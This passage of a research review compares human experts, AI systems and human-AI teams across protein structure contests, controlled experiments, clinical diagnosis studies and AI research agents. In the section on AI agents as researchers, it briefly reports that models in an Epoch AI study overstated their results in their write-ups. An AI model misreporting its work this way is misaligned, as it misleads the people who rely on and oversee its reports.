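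CASP16's entrants were not very good at picking the best of their own five models. PEZYFoldings, the best group at this, identified its best model for only about 60 per cent of targets. The assessors' main ranking credited each group with its best model. When they counted only each group's first choice in the main phase, they found no significant differences among the top 20 groups. Many groups relied on AlphaFold's own confidence scores to choose, so they added little independent judgement.

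General-purpose AI agents have the same trouble. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested agents that write and run their own code to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they had access to databases of sequences and structures, but they chose between their own attempts barely better than chance.

One phase of CASP16 shows how much computing power mattered. The organisers gave every entrant a large pool of ready-made AlphaFold models, typically 8,040 for each complex. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report in *Analysis and evaluation of CASP16 protein oligomer predictions* that the pool helped most of the top quarter of groups. Even strong groups had evidently been short of candidate models. Zhang and colleagues worry that CASP is turning into a "competition of scale", in which running more models counts for more than new methods.

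Another phase withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex. Every group in the top quarter did better once it knew those numbers. The Kihara lab ranked first across all phases when the assessors counted its best models, but dropped when they counted its first choices, mainly because it had guessed the wrong numbers of chains.

Comparing the best group with ColabFold, a free, easy-to-run version of AlphaFold, gives a rough idea of how much the groups' additions helped. On complexes without antibodies, the best group had an average DockQ of 0.55 in 2022, and ColabFold had 0.43. In 2024 the figures were 0.59 and 0.47. The centaurs' lead was 0.12 both times, although groups in 2024 could also use AlphaFold 3.

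### Antibodies

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular target, called its antigen. AlphaFold has trouble predicting how the two fit together because they have not evolved together across many species, so comparing related sequences does not show which positions touch. CASP16 included eight of these complexes, three of them with nanobodies, which are small antibodies made of a single chain.

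A group led by Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda did far better on them than AlphaFold 3. The table gives the DockQ scores reported by Yuan and colleagues. A score above 0.23 counts as acceptable and one above 0.8 as high quality.

| Target | Type | Kozakov group | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1204 | Nanobody | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| H1215 | Nanobody | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| H1222 | Antibody | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| H1223 | Antibody | 0.76 | 0.10 |
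| H1225 | Antibody | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| H1232 | Antibody | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| H1233 | Antibody | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| H1244 | Nanobody | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The Kozakov group had five acceptable models and AlphaFold 3 had two. The group mainly used docking, in which a program takes the separate shapes of two proteins, tries a huge number of ways to fit them together, and rates each one.

Zhang and colleagues write that the group did not use AlphaFold as its main framework, but the group's own paper, *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16*, describes a larger role for AlphaFold. For H1204, H1215 and H1233, its three best results, the group generated candidates with both AlphaFold and its own docking program, ClusPro, then refined and re-scored them all with AlphaFold 2. In all three cases, its first choice was also its best model. This was also a centaur's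 win, though the group used AlphaFold differently from the other centaurs.

The Kozakov group did much better on antibody targets than AlphaFold 3, even when the assessors ran AlphaFold 3 with 1,000 random seeds per target and used its confidence scores to choose among the 5,000 resulting models. The group's advantage seems to have come from a second source of candidates that did not depend on related sequences. People designed that method, but a computer can run it without them, so we can learn little from the result about how much human judgement helped on individual targets.

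Eight targets is also a small sample. On three of them, the Kozakov group produced an acceptable model and AlphaFold 3 did not, and the reverse never happened. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three such targets a quarter of the time. The size of the gaps on those targets makes luck less likely, but the assessors singled out this group after seeing dozens of groups' results, which makes luck more likely. They also do not claim that the group made a breakthrough.

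Results from CAPRI, a related contest that deals only with how molecules fit together, point the same way. *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era* covers 11 CAPRI targets and finds that human predictors still outperformed AI on the difficult ones, especially those with antibodies or nucleic acids (RNA and DNA). One team entered several CAPRI rounds both as a human group and with an automatic server. van Keulen, Reau and colleagues report that the human group produced acceptable models for three of ten targets and the server for one.

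Automatic methods have improved since CASP16. After the contest, a program called AF3Complex was tested on nine CASP16 complexes and produced two models better than any server's. On the two antibody complexes among the nine, it would have come second among automatic entries, according to *AF3Complex yields improved structural predictions of protein complexes*. The test was not blind because the experimental structures were already public, and the comparison leaves out the human groups.

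### Experts on RNA

In CASP16, 65 groups made predictions for the 42 targets that contained RNA or DNA. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts took the first three places. An entry's score on each target is the number of standard deviations by which it beat the average, or zero if it was below average. The table sums these scores over the single-molecule targets, using figures from CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis*.

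| Entry | Type | Targets attempted | Total score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vfold | Human | 32 | 26.4 | 0.83 |
| GuangzhouRNA-human | Human | 31 | 23.1 | 0.75 |
| KiharaLab | Human | 33 | 23.1 | 0.70 |
| Yang-Server | Server | 31 | 17.6 | 0.57 |
| AF3-server | AlphaFold 3 | 33 | 15.7 | 0.48 |
| kiharalab_server | Server | 27 | 2.6 | 0.10 |

Human experts had also outperformed deep-learning programs on RNA in 2022. But AlphaFold 3, which came ninth in this table, was never a strong AI system for RNA, so beating it there means much less than beating it on proteins would. RNA prediction is still in a "pre-AlphaFold era", according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*. On TM-score, which rates a model's overall shape from 0 to 1, nobody scored above 0.8 for a natural RNA unlike those already known. Kretsch and colleagues found no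 notable improvement over earlier contests after adjusting for target difficulty.

Most successes depended on a template, a similar structure that someone had already published. The entrants found an acceptable overall shape for 21 of the 36 single-molecule targets, and 19 of those had a template. AlphaFold 3 does not search for RNA templates, which helps explain why it ranked poorly on these targets. Both people and automatic programs can look for templates. Yang-Server, an automatic program, made better use of them than AlphaFold 3 did and finished ahead of GeneSilico's expert team.

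Vfold did uniquely well on RNAs with few known relatives. AlphaFold 3 ranked 19th on these RNAs and 8th on those with many known relatives. For some of the RNAs with few known relatives, published papers contained related sequences or experimental evidence that the assessors' automatic search had missed. More computing power does not replace the skill of finding and interpreting such evidence, though a program that could search the literature might acquire that skill.

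The expert groups KiharaLab and GeneSilico were also much better than any automatic method at recognising T-loops, a common type of bend in RNA. Kretsch and colleagues think these groups had knowledge that programs have yet to learn. But across all the small structural patterns the assessors checked, AlphaFold 3 and Yang-Server did about as well as the best human group.

Published work could also mislead people. Earlier papers had proposed a base-pairing pattern for one target, a short piece of DNA that binds dopamine, but the experimental structure has only two ordinary base pairs and matches neither those papers nor any of the predictions. Everyone also missed a T-loop in an RNA from a plant virus, although already published structures of related RNAs contain one. In those structures, the base that inserts into the loop belongs to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may be why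 both people and programs overlooked the loop.

Some labs submitted both a human entry and a server entry. KiharaLab scored 23.1 as a human group and 2.6 with its server, while GeneSilico scored 17.3 and 2.0. Expert judgement may not explain all of these gaps, because the human entries also had more time, covered more targets and may have used different software. ShanghaiTech's human and server entries had identical scores on nine targets, so a "human" entry does not always involve human judgement. To isolate the value of expertise, a lab would have to submit two entries made with the same software, computing power and time, and let an expert intervene in only one.

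### Results since 2024

In 2025 the data-science site Kaggle hosted an RNA contest for automatic programs. The top three scored about as well as CASP16's human winners, so the experts' lead may have lasted only about a year. The best program searched for templates and used no deep learning. CASP (2026) concludes from the two contests that deep-learning and older methods both fail badly when no similar structure is known.

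Newer programs may rely less on known related sequences. RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, builds a structure from the RNA's sequence and a list of which bases pair up. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that it predicted 12 of 14 RNAs correctly, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. Programs that use many related sequences still had an advantage on larger and more complicated RNAs.

The organisers of the 2026 round, CASP17, thought that CASP16 had shown a "performance plateau", so they chose targets in areas where deep learning had done badly. They gave immune complexes, including antibodies, a separate category.

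Xinhua (2026) reported on 30 November, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in the categories for single proteins, the number of chains in a complex, complexes overall and immune complexes. If the Kozakov group entered again, it has lost its lead on antibodies.

The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer, then rates the results and selects the best. Using better inputs and generating many candidates had already worked in 2024. People designed the system, but its success is not evidence that their judgement on individual proteins mattered.

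The report doesn't show how RNA experts compared with the team. It ranks the team first among servers for complexes of protein with RNA or DNA, so a human group may have done better. It gives no ranking for RNA alone.

### Foldit

In 2008, the University of Washington launched Foldit, an online game in which members of the public fold proteins by hand. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen and earn more points for shapes with lower estimated energy, which are more likely to be stable. Many players had no training in biology.

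In 2011 players modeled a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from a virus that infects monkeys. Researchers had X-ray data from the enzyme but had failed to work out its structure with automatic methods. The players' model was close enough to the real shape for the researchers to interpret the data. Players later redesigned part of another enzyme and made it more active. By 2019 they were also designing proteins from scratch, and laboratory tests showed that dozens of these folded into stable shapes.

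All this began before AlphaFold 2, and the players beat much weaker automatic methods. The protease would not be a fair test now, because its structure has been public since 2011 and AlphaFold was trained on public structures. The players' designs are better evidence of skill, since nobody could have copied them from a database, but automatic design has also improved greatly since then.

Foldit's players still took part in CASP in 2024, in the category for small molecules that bind to proteins. One of them worked out on the Foldit forum that the group called DrugIt was probably theirs.

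### Contests to design binders

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. Contest organisers make the submitted designs in a laboratory and measure how tightly each one binds. A poor design costs little more than the price of the test, so even a designer whose designs usually fail can contribute.

In 2024 the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio ran an open contest to design proteins that bind to EGFR, a receptor involved in several cancers. It tested 400 designs in the second round, and most did not bind. The winner, the biotechnology company Cradle, started from cetuximab, an antibody that doctors already use against cancer. Cradle kept the parts of cetuximab that touch the receptor and used AI to redesign the framework around them.

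Starting from a known antibody was a shrewd human choice because it avoided the hardest part of the task, finding anything that binds at all. Entrants who had a program invent a new protein still had to do that. Cradle's win therefore shows the value of a good starting point, but not that people design binders better than AI. It was also a win for a human-AI team, since AI made the changes to the antibody.

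AIntibody, an international contest for antibodies designed with AI, published its full results in August 2026. The winning company, Aureka, announced that its AI design surpassed the best experimental result (Aureka's *Nature Biotechnology*, 2026). This compares AI with antibodies found in the laboratory, not with antibodies designed by people.

Automatic programs no longer need a known antibody to start from. The Chinese company MoleculeMind used its MMDesign system to design nanobodies from scratch for more than ten disease targets. The company tested between 14 and 50 designs per target and found a binder for over 90 per cent of the targets, according to Zhao (2026), in *AI直接生成纳米抗体，中国团队首发AI生物药从头设计平台*. For TNFα, an inflammation protein whose flat surface is hard to bind, half of the 14 designs worked. In October 2026 UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026)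 announced an open-source design program that outperforms earlier ones on difficult problems.

A method can have a high success rate per target even if most of its designs fail. If each design has a 10 per cent chance of binding, independently of the others, 14 designs will include at least one binder 77 per cent of the time, and 50 designs more than 99 per cent of the time. MMDesign's result therefore cannot be compared directly with the share of designs that bound in Adaptyv's contest, which also used a different target. To find out whether starting from cetuximab would still be an advantage, a contest would have to give both approaches the same receptor and the same number of laboratory tests.

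## Controlled experiments on people, AI and the two together

The protein contests never gave an expert, a program and the two together the same software, time and computing power. Controlled experiments can come much closer to equal conditions, and researchers have run several hundred since 2020, mostly on short tasks such as spotting a fake review or reading a scan. On average, people do better with an AI's help than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. In 2026, four studies also compared AI agents with human scientists on research tasks. The agents did better in one and worse in the other three.

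### Three arms and a common scale

Many experiments test people alone and people using an AI, but not the AI alone. These experiments can show that the AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI would do by itself.

Experiments also keep score in different ways, such as accuracy, error or rated quality. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, needs one scale for all of them. The usual choice is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in scores:

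g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9).

M₁ is the team's average, M₂ is the average it is compared with, s is the standard deviation of individual scores, and N is the number of people in the two groups. J corrects a slight overestimate in small samples.

Suppose people alone get 70 per cent of answers right, the AI alone gets 80 and people using the AI get 76. The standard deviation is 12 points and each group has 20 people, which makes J 0.98. For people using the AI, g is then +0.49 against people alone and −0.33 against the AI alone. Without the AI-only comparison, the result would look like a success. By a common rule of thumb, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

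### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, went through 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported in enough detail how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, describe 106 experiments and yield 370 effects.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
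|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were the better partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – producing text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

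If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.64 means that the average person with an AI beats about 74 per cent of people working alone, which is a substantial benefit. But in the typical experiment, the stronger of the two, person or AI, scored higher alone than the two did together.

In more than 95 per cent of the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks.

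| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the team beat its better member by nine points. With the hotel reviews, it fell four points short of the AI because people rejected some correct advice. People were barely better than a coin toss at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. The tasks differ in other ways too. Someone who doubts the AI's label for a bird can look at the beak again, but a fake review may contain nothing to check.

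Results varied enormously between experiments. In the comparison with the better partner, an estimated 97.7 per cent of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance (I²). The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular hospital or office. The average for open-ended work is also uncertain, because it is based on only 34 effects and its confidence interval includes zero.

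The comparison is also a little unfair to teams. When the two partners are equally good, the team is compared with whichever one happened to score higher. With 20 people in a group, this alone would produce an apparent loss of about 0.1. The bias shrinks as groups get larger or the gap between the partners widens, so it can't account for a loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

The age of these experiments is a bigger limitation. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, programs that only sort cases into categories. Few of the systems tested qualify as strong AI systems.

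Participants may also have had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers and found that most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Teams tended to do better in the experiments that gave it. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. These opposite results may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall effect of explanations. But the re-analysis compares different experiments, and showing that feedback causes the improvement would require an experiment that varies the feedback itself.

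### Newer trials with language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. This time AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had screened 15,495 records and taken 1,955 effects from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier review.

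The result was much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. There is also far less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI by itself.

Using AI agents to carry out a review can introduce errors. An agent built on another company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also did small checks of their own, which they describe as a sanity check.

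The two reviews disagree about where the gains come from. In the older review, teams did best compared with the better partner when people were stronger than the AI. In the newer one, teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. When the person is the better partner, the two comparisons are the same, so the newer experiments give little support to the older review's figure of +0.46.

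Teams in the newer review did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval wide enough to include a sizeable loss. The researchers made many such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, so the benefit of dividing the work is promising but not established.

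Some individual experiments do show clear gains, like the stock-ordering experiment in which people improved on a language model's decisions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. They got 55.5 per cent right alone, while GPT-4o got 71 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B got 39 per cent.

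Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above GPT-4o's own score. Working with Llama raised it by 16 points, although Llama alone scored below the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received a written recommendation and could not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. People achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the improvement possible for someone who always knew whether to take the AI's answer or their own.

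Conversation may explain the difference, since it lets a person question a doubtful step or supply a missing fact. But the two experiments also used different people, tasks and AI systems. To isolate the effect of conversation, an experiment would have to give everyone the same model and let only half of them talk to it.

The people who scored highest alone were not always the best with an AI. The correlation between the two abilities was at most 0.64, and people whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI knew got more out of it. This skill will matter less if the AI makes few mistakes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 29 questions in 100 wrong. If a model got only five wrong, even a perfect partner could improve its score only slightly, while a careless one could still replace many right answers with wrong ones.

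### Doctors who overrule the AI

In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, a doctor gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one, so each decision can be traced. The last two columns of the table show how many times a doctor kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctor rightly overruled AI | Doctor wrongly overruled AI |
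|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

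In the last three studies, doctors using AI were more accurate than either doctors or the AI alone. The doctors in these studies were at least as accurate as the AI when working alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and when they overruled it, they were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that when an AI is clearly stronger, people rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

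Their own counts point to a different problem, which is that doctors often rejected the AI's advice when it was right and they were wrong. In the four unsuccessful studies, doctors in that position switched to the AI's answer only 16 to 41 per cent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 85 to 91 per cent of the time. On the endoscopy videos for bleeding risk, doctors would have gained five points by accepting everything the AI proposed.

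In the studies of spinal fractures and bowel growths, by contrast, doctors who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer about 80 per cent of the time. In the bowel study, they also gave up 540 correct answers after bad advice, more than a third of those the AI contradicted, but they corrected 827 of their own errors, for a net gain in correct answers.

These were also the only two of the seven studies that used a real AI rather than a simulated one. Doctors may have had more confidence in a working product, or the advice may have been easier to check on these images, but seven studies are too few to tell. The X-ray study, which has the biggest gain, covers only 288 decisions.

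None of the studies had a separate group of doctors who looked at each case twice without AI, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. In the bowel study, doctors reached the correct answer 245 times after both they and the AI had been wrong, which they could not have done by following the AI. They also abandoned 173 correct answers that the AI had agreed with.

Using AI may also make doctors perform worse without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, discussed by Margondai and colleagues, examined experienced doctors whose clinics had begun using AI in colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many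 adenomas they were likely to have. If the effect is real, teams of doctors and AI could look better over time compared with doctors alone merely because the doctors have become worse at working without AI.

### Microsoft's study of difficult diagnoses

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared doctors with its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system has several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each test against its cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the doctor or AI asks questions and orders tests one step at a time, while a separate language model, the Gatekeeper, reveals the findings from the patient's file.

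Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Doctors got 22 per cent right from memory and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet search. On more ordinary emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

Critics had faulted the earlier version because its doctors, who averaged 20 per cent, could not use a search engine or consult colleagues. The new figures address the first restriction but not the second. Reference material raised the doctors' score by 14 points, which still left them 47 points behind the AI. But the doctors were generalists, and 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals send cases this difficult to specialists or to a team. The study is strong evidence that the AI beats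 a lone generalist at this exercise, but it does not show how the AI would compare with the specialists who normally treat such patients.

Microsoft's reported results also cover only doctors and the AI, MAI-DxO, working separately. Without results for doctors using the AI, they can't show whether a doctor would improve its diagnoses or make them worse. The AI missed about 52 of the 304 hard cases, but a doctor who can solve only 36 per cent of such cases may find it hard to tell which ones it got wrong.

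The simulation does not show what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Using the AI in a real emergency department would also test whether it can work from what patients say, without a Gatekeeper answering every question from a complete file.

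### AI agents as researchers

Researchers often have to decide what is worth trying, whereas diagnosis has a known right answer. Four studies from the second half of 2026 compared AI with people on parts of a researcher's job.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a method for training AI, then compared their results with those of a recent human-devised method the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

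Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from research not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested research judgement alone in *TASTE*. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picked the one in each pair that they thought experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), and they did no better. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

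The best model's 60 per cent agreement on 92 pairs amounts to about 55 pairs, compared with an average of 46 from guessing. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, and the chance is higher when the best of several models is selected. Models may never have had much skill at this task, so the November results do not necessarily mean that they have got worse.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. At Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small, freely available language models. The agents succeeded with all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

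### Why the research studies disagree

| Study | What the AI had to do | What the researchers measured | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Invent a training method | Share of a known gain | One method that had already worked |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question | Verdict of the original researchers | The original researchers' standards |
| *TASTE* | Choose the better proposal | Agreement with experts | Other people's agreement with the experts |
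| Chen and colleagues | Reduce a known fault | Size of the reduction | Ideas from 28 researchers |

The method of scoring explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues picked faults that a test could measure, so each idea could be judged by whether it lowered the score. This resembles the programming contests with automatic scoring, where AI had already overtaken people. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score to improve. They had to work out what a good answer would look like, and the people best placed to judge thought they had failed.

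This can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's task had a measurable result too. Epoch AI also set a much higher human standard, a method that had already proved itself, chosen from everything that people working on AI training had tried. Chen and colleagues used the ideas of 28 people, however good or bad those turned out to be. If one idea in 200 were as good as the method Epoch AI chose, 28 ideas would include one that good only about 13 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore beat the 28 researchers quite consistently and still come nowhere near the best method in the field.

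The agents in the Anthropic study also entered their best methods. Picking the best of many attempts is a sensible way to do research when tests are easy to run, but it favours whichever side can run more of them. The faults were in small models, so the methods might not work as well in large ones.

Judging research seems harder for AI than carrying it out. The inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's study and the poor choices on *TASTE* both fit this. However, *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to find out which were better. People disagreed with the experts' choices on almost a quarter of the pairs. Experts can also share a mistaken preference, and a model that didn't follow it would score lower.

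The rejections by the original researchers raise a similar doubt, since people who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach to it. There were also only two questions. Still, the agents had finished the engineering and failed at the part a human partner might have supplied. None of the four results comes from such a partnership, so they show where AI fell short of people or beat them, but not whether a researcher directing the same agents would have done better than either alone.

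Epoch AI's test is already hard to repeat. Two newer models did better on it, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores no longer measure the ability to invent a method. Even with that exposure, they did not fully solve the task.

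## When a weaker partner can still improve the result

None of those studies tested a researcher working with the AI agents, but simple arithmetic shows what such a partner could add. Much depends on whether anyone can check the answers. When a doctor and a program disagree about a scan, the doctor usually has to decide on the spot which reading to trust, so a partner who is often wrong can easily make the diagnoses worse. But a mathematician who finds a larger arrangement of spheres can have a computer confirm it, so even a partner who is often wrong does no harm to the search.

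### Right and wrong overrides

Take a series of yes-or-no judgements, and suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the team keeps their answer. The team's answer then differs from the AI's only when the person overrides it. Overriding a wrong answer gains a case, and overriding a right answer loses one. So

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = P(right override) − P(wrong override).

The team beats the AI if and only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, this condition is also enough for complementarity, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

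Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's. The table shows the expected results in 1,000 cases.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right | 40 | 0.8 |
| AI right, person wrong | 190 | 199.8 |
| All disagreements | 230 | 200.6 |
| Share of disagreements in which the person is right | 17% | 0.4% |

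Someone who settled every disagreement with the 95 per cent AI by tossing a coin would lower the team's accuracy to 87.5 per cent. To help, the person has to override selectively. Rejecting 20 of the 40 wrong answers and only 10 of the 190 right ones would raise the team's accuracy to 96 per cent. To break even, the person must be 4.75 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With the 99.9 per cent AI, that figure is about 250.

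A weaker partner who knows which of their own judgements to trust can still improve the result. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, an override is more likely to be right than wrong only on cases where the person is more accurate than the AI. Suppose the person is 99 per cent accurate on some easily recognised type of case. If the AI is 95 per cent accurate and the two disagree on one of these cases, the person is right 84 per cent of the time. If the AI is 99.9 per cent accurate, the person is right only 9 per cent of the time and should accept the AI's answer.

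Reviewing disagreements also takes time. If each review takes five minutes, the person spends about half an hour for every correctable error by the 95 per cent AI, and about 21 hours for every one by the 99.9 per cent AI. This assumes that the person always recognises the error. Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity" because of time demands like these.

Teams do sometimes change an answer that both partners gave. In the study of spinal X-rays, doctors corrected 10 diagnoses that they and the AI had both got wrong, but introduced errors into 16 that both had got right. The net loss of six cases was small compared with the 36 they gained by overriding the AI.

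Two partners who separately reach the same answer can have good reason to change it when they combine their evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5 per cent, so either partner alone would conclude that the patient is probably healthy. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 per cent.

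### Broken legs

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas in a 1954 book, described the kind of knowledge that justifies overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is, because it doesn't take the injury into account and the injury is enough on its own to predict that he won't go.

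Such facts are rare. Suppose they turn up in 20 of 10,000 cases, and that an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time overall is wrong in 18 of those 20. A person who overrides it in all 20 corrects 18 errors and introduces two, which raises the team's accuracy to 95.16 per cent. But if the person also mistakenly sees such facts in 40 ordinary cases, those overrides will lose about 38 right answers and correct about two wrong ones, leaving the team less accurate than the AI alone.

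Experts who feel free to make exceptions have a poor record. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 later studies that compared experts with formulas. The experts did better in at most 5 per cent. Most of those formulas were far simpler than a modern AI system.

The RNA experts in the 2024 structure contest had an advantage because they found evidence in published papers that the automatic search had missed. An advantage of this kind lasts until someone gives the program the same information.

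### Shared errors

The calculations so far assumed independent errors, but a person and an AI may well find the same cases hard. Error correlation measures this tendency, and is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same cases.

If the errors of the 95 per cent AI and the 80 per cent person have a correlation of 0.3, the person is right on only 14 of the AI's 50 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 40 if the errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of about 0.46, the person also gets all 50 wrong and so can't correct any of them. With the 99.9 per cent AI, a correlation of only 0.06 is enough for the person to get all of the AI's errors wrong too.

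Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that no rule for combining two partners' answers and stated confidence into one answer can beat the better partner once the correlation between the partners' errors reaches a certain threshold. Their model assumes that each partner's evidence follows a bell curve and that confidence reflects the strength of the evidence. It does not cover conversations in which the partners work out a new answer together.

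The exact threshold is hard to rely on. For two partners with the same accuracy a, their formula gives a²/(1 − a), which they describe as exact only when both are close to guessing. It gives 0.5 at 50 per cent accuracy and 3.2 at 80 per cent, which is above the maximum correlation of 1, though they use 0.8 in their own example. Their claim that nothing can help above the threshold also looks too strong. If two equally good partners each have a noisy reading of the same case, and the noise follows a joint bell curve, averaging the readings helps a little unless the noise is identical.

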